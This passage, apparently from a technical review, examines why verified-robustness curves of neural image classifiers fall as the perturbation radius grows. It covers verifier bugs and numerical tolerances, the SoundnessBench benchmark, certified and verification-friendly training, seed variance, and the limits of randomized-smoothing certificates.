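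These calculations use the true worst-case margin, which is usually unknown. The sampled margin M̂ can only be equal to it or higher, so the numerator of G has two parts:

M̂ − L_IBP = (M̂ − m) + (m − L_IBP).

The numerator has two parts, the amount by which sampling missed the true minimum and the interval error. A small numerator proves that both parts are small, but a large one does not show which part is large.

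Suppose Γ = −0.3 and ε = 1, and the samples miss every value of s below −0.5. The lowest sampled margin is then 0.2 and the interval bound is −1.3, which gives G = 7.5. The input is not robust, because its true worst-case margin is −0.3, but these results make it look robust with a loose bound. Such a miss is unlikely when the input is a single number, but samples can easily miss a small region when the input has 3,072 numbers.

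G has two other limitations. First, because G divides by the margin, it becomes very large near the boundary. An interval gap of 1.0 gives G = 5 when the margin is 0.2 and G = 1,000 when the margin is 0.001. Second, G measures how loose the interval bounds are, not how loose the failed verifier's bounds are. With Γ = 0.2 and ε = 1, G is 5 even though the triangle relaxation is exact.

So for trained networks, a high G is a reason to try a tighter verifier, but it isn't evidence that the input is robust. If a network's worst-case margin is known, researchers can replace M̂ with the true value, and the numerator becomes the interval error.

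### When the verifier is wrong

The argument so far assumes that every proof and counterexample is correct. Researchers can test this assumption on networks with known answers. A false counterexample marks a robust input as refuted, which overstates the loss of robustness, while a false proof marks a non-robust input as verified, which can hide the loss entirely.

Troxell and colleagues ran verifiers on the 225 cases, all of which were supposed to be robust. Marabou reported five counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. The researchers attribute many of these to numerical tolerances. When ε was 0.999 of the exact radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist.

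If r* is 0.02, a perturbation of 0.999 r* is only 0.00002 short of the boundary. If the worst-case margin falls by 1 per unit of ε near that point, the remaining margin is also 0.00002. A solver that accepts constraint violations of up to 0.0001 would treat the two classes as tied and report a counterexample.

Rounding causes similar trouble because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores in two programs. ReluSplitter's proof of equivalence holds only for exact arithmetic, so Li and Nguyen keep the scaling factors in a range that avoids large rounding errors. They saw no verifier give contradictory answers on the original and split networks,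 though nnenum sometimes crashed on the split ones.

The false proofs came from an ordinary programming error. To prove robustness, a verifier must rule out a counterexample for every wrong class. Under certain settings, the tool returned only the result for the last class it checked. For example, if an image of a cat could be misclassified as "dog" but not as "truck", and "truck" was checked last, the tool reported that the image was robust. Troxell and colleagues exposed the error by setting ε above the exact radius, where any proof of robustness must be false.

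### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed a benchmark, *SoundnessBench*, to catch false proofs. They were motivated partly by the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported proofs for the entire vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could produce a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs in 2026 were on a benchmark of the same name, which makes them worth checking but does not show that they are wrong.

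A useful test needs counterexamples that exist but are hard to find, because most verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. The researchers choose a random perturbation inside the ball and a random wrong class, then train the network towards two conflicting goals, which are to predict the wrong class at the chosen point and the correct class at every other point an attack tries.

The training stops rewarding the wrong class once it leads by a small set amount, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. The network also trains against attack points from several recent rounds at once, because training only on the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress. Afterwards, the researchers discard any case in which a stronger attack finds a counterexample or the planted point is not one.

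The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. It also contains ordinary cases, so that developers cannot assume every case is non-robust. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

A 60-case version, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, was part of the 2026 competition.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
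| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

At least 45 of the 60 cases are not robust, and SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of the counterexamples. A curve based on that attack would have shown 100% of the inputs surviving, when at most 25% are robust. For these networks, nearly all of the gap between the share of inputs proved robust and the share that survive the attack comes from the weak attack rather than a loose verifier. The penalties show that verifiers still make mistakes, but the results don't show whether those mistakes were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

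Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers because its networks encode logical formulas, 50 that have a solution and 50 that do not. The encoding is much the same as the one in the hardness proof in the first section. Four tools decided all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, even though its method is simple.

### The stricter rule for counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this rule is flawed because a tolerance on the input enlarges the ball and so changes the question. If an image's critical radius is 0.020001, one tool can correctly prove robustness at 0.02 while another submits a counterexample at distance 0.020001, and the old rule could count both as correct.

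In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie inside the specified region, with no tolerance. The organisers ran the input through the network in a fixed version of a standard program and checked the resulting scores. If the scores violated the property exactly, the organisers counted the counterexample as correct and could use it to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof. If the scores only came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise other tools.

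In this report, an input should count as refuted only if it has a counterexample of the first kind. With the second kind, the property still holds by a small margin in the reference program, so the input is better left unresolved. The number of these cases is worth reporting at each radius, because they are so close to the boundary that the choice of program can change the verdict.

The rule does not remove the underlying problem. The reference program also rounds its results, while many verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that makes borderline verdicts reproducible.

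### Do constructed networks resemble trained ones?

The strongest reason for doubt is that the hard parts of these networks are artificial. ReluSplitter adds neurons in opposite pairs that a program could detect and merge. One extra constraint per pair, such as the multi-neuron inequality described earlier, restores an exact answer for the two-neuron example. In several VeriStress-GT constructions, all the wrong classes score exactly zero, which does not happen in any trained classifier. A developer could tune a tool to recognise these patterns without improving it on real networks.

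The overall percentages also depend on the mix of cases. If Troxell and colleagues had included more mutually exclusive networks and fewer of the layer-by-layer shrinking kind, every tool except PyRAT would probably have verified a smaller share. The rankings do not carry over reliably to other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN verified the most constructed cases, but in the same study PyRAT did best on MNIST_FC, with 47 correct results out of 90. Marabou did best on Oval21, with 20 correct out of 30, compared with only 8 for PyRAT.

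Although these examples are artificial, the mechanism also occurs in ordinary trained networks. Their neurons share inputs too, and relaxations that ignore this fail to verify many robust images, as the comparisons on ordinary MNIST networks showed. ReluSplitter artificially changes how a trained network computes its function, but it preserves the function itself, including its decision boundary and critical radii. SoundnessBench's networks get their counterexamples through gradient-based training rather than hand-set weights, although nobody would choose that training objective in practice.

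One constructed network is enough to show that a verified count can collapse while robustness stays the same, and the split MNIST networks are a particularly clear case. Constructed networks can also expose software errors, since a proof that is false on one of them is still an error. But we cannot use these experiments to work out how much of a decline on someone else's trained network is due to the verifier. Splitting neurons in that network would show how sensitive the chosen verifier is to extra instability, but the neurons that a larger ball destabilises are not redundant copies and may be easier or harder for the verifier to handle.

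## Does the way a network was trained change the answer?

Training changes the function a network computes, unlike splitting neurons, which changes only how the network computes it. Training can therefore change both the worst-case margin and the verifier's error. It also affects how to interpret a falling verified-robustness curve, because many published curves use a different network at each radius.

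### One network at several radii, or a new network for each

A fixed-network curve plots results for the same weights at every radius, so accuracy on unperturbed images stays constant and the number of robust inputs can only stay level or fall. A retrained curve uses a new network at each radius, trained to be verifiable at that radius. Its fall therefore includes any accuracy that researchers gave up to make the networks verifiable at larger radii.

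The usual CIFAR-10 results at perturbation radii of 2/255 and 8/255 come from networks trained separately for each radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* gives a 2026 example, with results averaged over six training runs per radius.

| | Trained and tested at 2/255 | Trained and tested at 8/255 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 81.59% | 55.18% | −26.41 |
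| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 70.62% | 36.40% | −34.22 |
| Verified accuracy | 64.43% | 35.05% | −29.38 |

Verified accuracy fell by 29.38 points between the two radii. The share of misclassified images rose by 26.41 points and the share that AutoAttack refuted rose by 7.81, while the unresolved share fell by 4.84. Most of the decline therefore comes from images that the second network gets wrong without any perturbation. Only 1.35% of images are unresolved at 8/255, so a loose verifier can explain at most 1.35 points of the fall.

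These results say little about how either network behaves at the other radius. Because robustness cannot increase with the radius, we can still put limits on the missing entries:

| Network trained for | Robust share at 2/255 | Robust share at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.4–70.6% | 0–70.6% |
| 8/255 | 35.1–55.2% | 35.1–36.4% |

The network trained for 8/255 classifies only 55.2% of unperturbed images correctly, so it can lose at most 20.1 points between the two radii. The published fall of 29.4 points therefore can't be the fall for that network alone. The other network's fall could be anything from zero to 70.6 points.

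When networks are retrained for each perturbation size, the fall in verified accuracy also depends on the kind of network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained ReLU networks whose verified accuracy fell 29 points, from 65.08% at 2/255 to 35.84% at 8/255. They compare these with SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its scores can change. Its verified accuracy fell 17 points, from 56.94% to 40.39%.

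Tuning also affects how far verified accuracy falls. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retuned an older method, CROWN-IBP, and raised its verified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94% at 2/255 and from 32.59% to 34.41% at 8/255, so the fall between the two radii grew from 24.5 to 26.5 points. The tuning sometimes resulted in a training radius larger than the test radius, so the radius reported with a result is not always the one used in training.

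The curve can look very different when the network stays fixed. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a large convolutional MNIST network with PGD attacks at radius 0.3, then tested it at three radii with a limit of 120 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN verified 87.8% of images at 0.1, 0.2% at 0.2 and none at 0.3, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 97.6% to 95.5% to 91.3%. The average running time at 0.3 was 106.6 seconds. If refutations were nearly instant, about 11% of the images were refuted and the other 89% timed out. Almost all of the drop in verified images therefore comes from images the verifier left unresolved, whereas the unresolved share on the retrained CIFAR-10 curve was small and shrinking.

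### Three kinds of training

Ordinary training lowers a loss on unperturbed images. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation an attack finds, which is an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Certified training lowers a loss computed from a verifier's bounds, which is an overestimate.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares adversarially trained "teacher" networks with certified "student" networks trained partly to imitate them. The verified shares cover the first 500 test images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image.

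| Images and radius | Training | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

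(The last verified share is slightly higher than the accuracy under attack because the two cover different sets of images.)

At 2/255, the two CIFAR-10 networks withstand attacks on similar numbers of images, but the verifier proves over 50 times as many images robust on the certified network as on the adversarially trained one. This doesn't show that the certified network is more robust, because the share of images on which the adversarially trained network is truly robust could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%.

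Melis and colleagues report a verified share of "approximately zero" for their own adversarially trained networks, but they tested only ten images per network. Even if a quarter of all images were verifiable, ten random images would all fail verification about 6% of the time. The test on 500 images is much stronger evidence.

The closest comparison for training without perturbations is a CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained to match a teacher's predictions on clean images only. It reached 89.89% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 30.72% at 2/255. A similar network kept only 0.52% accuracy at 8/255. No verifier could have proved either network robust on a larger share of images at those perturbation sizes.

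At 2/255, the main reason for a low verified count depends on how the network was trained. On the network trained on clean images, at least 69% of images are not robust. On the adversarially trained network, most images are unresolved. On the certified network, only about 6% are unresolved, and nearly all the other unverified images are not robust.

### How certified training reduces looseness

The most common form of certified training uses interval bounds. For each wrong class, it replaces the actual margin in the loss with a lower bound on the margin. Since L(ε) = m(ε) − e(ε), training can raise the bound L(ε) by increasing the worst-case margin m(ε), reducing the error e(ε), or both.

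A small change to the two-neuron network shows the difference. Give the second neuron an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

μ(s) = Γ + ReLU(s + 1) − w·ReLU(s).

For ε up to 1, the worst-case margin is Γ + 1 − ε for any w. The interval bound is Γ + 1 − ε − wε, so the error is wε. Raising Γ by 0.1 raises both the margin and the bound by 0.1, which makes the network more robust. Lowering w from 1 to 0 removes the error but doesn't change the worst-case margin, so the network is no more robust than before. With Γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.6, lowering w this way raises the bound from 0 to 0.6, and the input can then be verified.

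The slope of the bound with respect to w is −ε, so training at a larger radius penalizes w more strongly. In a real network, the weights that widen the intervals may also help distinguish classes, so reducing them can lower accuracy.

Most recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss.

Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with one that makes the student's predictions on attacked images match the teacher's predictions on clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, they varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. The test radius was 1/255 throughout, so verified accuracy can fall sharply without a larger perturbation, even while accuracy under attack improves.

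### Why looser bounds often train better

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a tighter relaxation is a worse choice for training, even though it verifies more inputs on a fixed network. They trained the same MNIST architecture with five relaxations and measured the share of inputs verified at radius 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness by the area under its verified curve on one ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

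| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Verified at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval ranges for hidden layers | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals only at unstable neurons and keeps exact linear formulas elsewhere. It is provably tighter than plain intervals, so it would verify at least 86.8% of images on the network trained with intervals. Weights that score at least 86.8% under hBox therefore exist, but training with hBox found weights that score only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues prove the general version, which is that a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse if training always found the best weights.

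They attribute the problem to two properties that make the loss harder to minimise and that intervals don't have. The first is discontinuity. If a neuron's input range is −0.99 to 1, CROWN gives the lower line a slope of 1, and the neuron's lower bound is −0.99. If a small change in the weights moves the range to −1.01 to 1, the slope switches to 0 and the bound jumps to 0. The gradient on one side of such a jump gives no information about the other side. The second is sensitivity, meaning that the bound depends on the weights in a complicated, non-linear way.

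De Bartolomeis and colleagues found exceptions to the paradox, where training with tighter relaxations worked better. These were under the ℓ2 norm, and under the ℓ∞ norm for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. However, they measured the networks' errors under AutoAttack, not how many images a verifier could prove robust.

### Does certified training cost real robustness?

The same 2023 study compared certified training with adversarial training as the radius grew. It used CIFAR-10 and a dataset of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, where the network had to classify each point by its sphere. For both datasets, the researchers trained new networks at each ℓ2 radius, using a relaxation equivalent to Fast-Lin for certified training. The certified networks had higher error rates than the adversarially trained ones, with and without attacks, and the gap widened steadily with the radius.

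A loose verifier at test time cannot explain this gap, because AutoAttack measured the errors. Each extra error of the certified networks is an actual misclassification, either of the original input or of a perturbed input that AutoAttack found. The true gap in robustness could still be smaller than the measured one, since AutoAttack may have missed more counterexamples on the adversarially trained networks.

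Newer methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. In 2023, for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the best certified network was up to 15 points behind in accuracy under attack. In the 2026 comparison above, the certified student is behind by 2.6 points under attack at 2/255 and 4.8 at 8/255. Its ordinary accuracy is behind by 6.7 and 23.0 points, so the loss still grows with the radius. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Melis and colleagues found almost no loss. Their certified network kept 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 93.83% for its teacher, and its verified accuracy was 93.98%.

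### Verification-friendly networks

Some researchers try to make networks easier to verify without training directly on a verifier's final bounds. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalises each unstable neuron by adding the smaller of |l| and u to the loss, where l to u is the neuron's input range. A range of −0.4 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.4. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) pushes the slope of each ReLU's upper line away from one half and towards either 0 (the slope for a neuron that is always off) or 1 (always on).

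Liu and colleagues train networks without using bounds. At each training step, they search the ball for the perturbation that most changes the neurons' inputs and the network's prediction, then penalise the difference. On the large MNIST network, this raised the share of stable neurons at test radius 0.2 from 10.0% with PGD training to 68.7%. The verified share rose from 0.2% to 46.3%, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 95.5% to 96.0%.

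The results for a smaller network are less straightforward. This table compares PGD training alone with PGD training combined with the consistency penalty.

| Test radius | PGD alone: verified | PGD alone: survived attack | Combined: verified | Combined: survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 91.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% |
| 0.3 | 35.5% | 83.3% | 52.3% | 68.1% |

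If the attack and the verifier ran on the same images, the combined network is less robust than the original by at least 95.0 − 89.8 = 5.2 points at 0.1 and at least 4.8 points at 0.2. At 0.3, its verified share is 16.8 points higher, but the ranges of possible robust shares overlap, so its true robustness could be higher or lower than the original's. Someone who saw only the verified shares at 0.3 might recommend the combined network as more robust, although it is less robust at both smaller radii.

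Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, alter the weights after training. For each layer in turn, they solve a linear program that minimizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The program must preserve the network's answers on a set of validation images and which neurons are on or off for each image. In the strictest version, the neurons' outputs on those images also stay the same.

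For a network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons, this raised the share that DeepPoly verified at radius 0.01 from 27% to 84%.

### More robust, or only easier to prove?

Much of that 57-point gain came from easier proofs. SafeDeep, a tighter method, verified 76% of the images on the original network, where DeepPoly verified only 27%. DeepPoly verified 84% after the change, so at least 60% of the images were verified both by SafeDeep before the change and by DeepPoly after it. Subtracting the 27% that DeepPoly had verified before leaves at least 33% of the images that were newly verified although the original network was already robust on them.

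Baninajjar and colleagues also found real gains. They ran Marabou on their smallest network before and after the change, with a limit of 600 seconds for each of 1,800 cases. Each case pairs one of 200 images with one of nine wrong classes.

| Verdict before | Robust after | Not robust after | Timed out after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 | 805 |
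| Timed out | 927 | 0 | 27 | 954 |
| Total | 1,237 | 275 | 288 | 1,800 |

The number of proofs rose from 41 to 1,237. Of the 1,196 new proofs, 269 are for cases where the original network had a counterexample, so at least 22% of the gain comes from greater robustness. The verifier had timed out on the other 927. The altered network may be more robust in those cases, or it may only be easier to verify.

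The original network is robust on at most 41 + 954 = 995 cases and the altered one on at least 1,237, so the altered network is robust on at least 242 more. The result may not hold for larger networks, because over 75% of their cases timed out.

The same reasoning applies to any two networks tested on the same images at the same radius. The second network is certainly more robust if its verified share exceeds the share that survived attack on the first. A counterexample on the first network and a proof on the second show a gain on that image. To show that an image only became easier to verify, a researcher must prove robustness on both networks, which may require a slower verifier for the first. Equal accuracy under attack is weaker evidence, because the attack may miss different numbers of counterexamples on the two networks.

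### How much depends on the random seed?

Even networks trained in the same way can have very different verified counts. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with ordinary training, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

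| Radius ε | Mean verified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Ordinary accuracy varied less than the verified shares did, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. This is partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together, while no similar rule limited the variation in verified shares.

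Because the curve is steep, small differences between networks can also produce large gaps in the verified share. The mean share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 of radius, so a network whose verified count drops at a radius 0.001 smaller than average could be 30 points below the mean at 0.007. Le and Cao tested a second dataset, images of frost on Mars, at radii from 0.0003 to 0.0009 and found smaller standard deviations, between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

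The choice of images does not explain the MNIST results. When the researchers split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' counts on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher. But the study does not separate refuted images from timeouts, so the seeds may have changed the networks' robustness, their ease of verification or both. A collapse at 0.007 is early, since the ordinarily trained MNIST networks described above had average critical radii at least four times as large. Timeouts could be the reason, but the architectures and image preprocessing also differ.

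For ordinarily trained networks like these, comparing one network of each kind tells us very little. The standard deviation across seeds is 28.9 points, so the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 41 points from the seeds alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two training methods at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 131 networks per method.

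For networks with certified training, Le and Cao go too far in arguing that this variation casts doubt on published improvements in certified robustness, which were all below 10 points in the 11 papers they surveyed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* trained each configuration with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. The six-run averages in the first table of this section have 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. An improvement of several points is well outside that variation, but one of half a point may not be.

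### A crossed design

To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the training radius, test radius, verifier and seed independently. It would also run the same strong attack on every network at every test radius, and record a verdict for each image. Each comparison would then answer a different question:

| Compare | Keep fixed | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test radii | network, verifier, images | how the verified count falls on one network |
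| Verifiers | network, test radius, images | a minimum for the looser verifier's missed proofs |
| Training radii | test radius, verifier, images | the combined effect of training on robustness and ease of proof |
| Seeds | everything else | how much the result varies by chance |

The attack results help interpret the first and third comparisons because they put an upper limit on how many of the unverified images can be robust. Published results usually cover only the cells where the training and test radii match.

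Using more than one verifier matters because verifiers can rank training methods differently. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that, at 2/255, CROWN verified 53.21% of CIFAR-10 images on a network trained with interval bounds and 50.09% on one trained with a mixed loss. But PGD-style training in the mixed loss leaves more work for branch and bound. The paper also reports that the original version of the mixed-loss network reached 63.24% with complete verification, while the interval-trained network survived attack on only 57.50% of images. CROWN alone would therefore rank the less robust network first.

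A modest version of the design could train networks in four ways, using ordinary training and certified training at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, with five seeds for each. Testing these 20 networks at four radii on 1,000 images gives 80,000 queries. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, the complete verifier would need at most about 2,200 hours on one graphics processor. Many of the queries would be unnecessary, because a proof at one radius also holds at smaller radii and a counterexample also holds at larger ones. Five seeds should be plenty for the certified networks, but the ordinary ones might need many more.

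None of the studies in this section covers the whole design. Liu and colleagues come closest. They compare several training methods at three test radii and run an attack at each, but they use only one verifier, and the MNIST networks in their comparison were all trained at the same radius. Baninajjar and colleagues use two fast verifiers at five radii but don't run an attack at each. Le and Cao vary the seed but report neither attacks nor timeouts.

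## Does the same ambiguity arise when robustness is certified by random sampling?

The verifiers described so far work from a network's weights, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images. The number of certified images still falls as the radius grows, and a loose certificate can cause part of that fall.

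### How a vote gives a radius

To make a noisy copy, the method adds an independent random number to every input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base network is most likely to choose for such a copy. Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that the same class wins the vote everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

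R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof finds the base network that would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ, among all networks with the same p. This network's wrong answers fill the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, its winning class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote, which is above one half when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

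Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then count how many of n new copies, usually 100,000, the network assigns to that class. They turn the count into a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α = 0.001, and use it in place of p. If the bound is not above one half, the method abstains.

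A certified image is therefore robust with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a tiny perturbation may still make the base network misclassify the image. One run, with no timeouts, gives a certified radius for each image, and these radii determine how many images are certified at any given radius.

### Three reasons an image can drop out

Let R_n be the radius certified from n samples, R the radius the formula would give if p were known exactly, and R* the critical radius of the vote. With at least 99.9% confidence, R_n ≤ R ≤ R*. The reason an image is uncertified depends on where the perturbation radius falls:

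| Perturbation radius | Why the image is not certified |
|---|---|
| Between R_n and R | Too few samples |
| Between R and R* | The certificate uses only p |
| Above R* | The vote is no longer robust |

### The ceiling set by the number of samples

Suppose all n noisy copies get the same answer. If the class had probability p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n samples can certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001:

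| Samples n | Highest possible bound on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 |

A base network that gives the same answer to every image is robust at every radius, but 100,000 samples certify it only up to 3.81σ. (Cohen and colleagues write that certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.) On real networks, they found that certified accuracy declines gradually and then drops to zero at the largest radius the samples can certify. That drop is caused by the limited number of samples, so it is not evidence about robustness at larger radii.

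Too few samples also shorten the certified radius below the ceiling. This table assumes that the observed vote share equals p:

| Vote share | Radius if p were known | Certified, n = 1,000 | Certified, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28σ | 1.11σ | 1.26σ |
| 99.9% | 3.09σ | 2.36σ | 3.00σ |

With 1,000 samples, the first image loses 0.17σ of certified radius and the second loses 0.73σ. The sampling error is therefore largest for the images that should stay certified at the largest radii, much as a relaxation's error tends to grow with the size of the perturbation ball.

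### How much the sample size matters in practice

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) measured this effect on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. The table shows the average certified radius for σ = 0.25.

| Images | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
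| ImageNet | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |

Seferis and colleagues found that, across all their noise levels, cutting n from 10,000 to 1,000 shortened the average radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. Cutting n to 100 removed about half. They also derived an approximate rule that n samples give a fraction 1 − 1.64z/√n of the radius that unlimited samples would give, with z = 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule predicts losses of 12% and 51% for the two cuts, so it underestimates the ImageNet loss from the cut to 1,000. The ceiling may explain this, because the rule ignores it and it matters most for images with nearly unanimous votes.

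Average certified radius is a poor summary of robustness. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. On CIFAR-10, a network that always predicts "cat" is right on a tenth of the images, and its certified radius on those images grows without limit as n rises. They recommend reporting the distribution of p instead, which would let readers estimate the certified curve for any number of samples.

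The pattern also holds for a much larger model. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about pictures, noisy images paired with harmful requests. A second model judged whether each response was harmful. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius from 100 samples was about half that from 10,000, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. For one request, most responses to noisy images were harmful, so no number of samples could have certified a refusal.

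Newer methods mainly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) stops sampling as soon as there is enough evidence to decide whether an image can be certified at a chosen radius. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this took 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method.

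Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the vote share from the original image, so one run replaces up to 10,000 noisy ones. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling. They choose a safety offset on a separate set of images and subtract it from each predicted share, which also puts a ceiling on the radius their method can certify. An offset of 0.01, for example, would limit the radius to σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33σ, even for an image with a unanimous vote.

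### Why unlimited samples would not be enough

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, some base network with the same class probabilities would change its vote. A method that uses only the class probabilities therefore can't certify a larger radius. But the vote of the actual network being certified may stay the same well beyond R.

Two toy networks show the difference. Each has a single input s, the image is at s = 0, and σ = 1. Network E answers wrongly whenever s is above 1.10, and network F answers wrongly only when s is between 1 and 2. In both cases about 86.4% of noisy copies get the right answer, so the certified radius is at most 1.10, which is exactly where network E's vote changes. Network F's vote is robust at every radius, because even at the worst position, s = 1.5, only 38% of the copies fall between 1 and 2 and the right answer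 wins with 62%. More samples still would not raise its certified radius above 1.10.

The usual procedure loses further information by treating all the other classes as a single opponent. If "cat" gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, it abstains. The full formula in Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses both probabilities:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) = 0.36σ.

Using it requires confidence bounds for several classes at once, which makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) reduces this loosening by merging unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups instead of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

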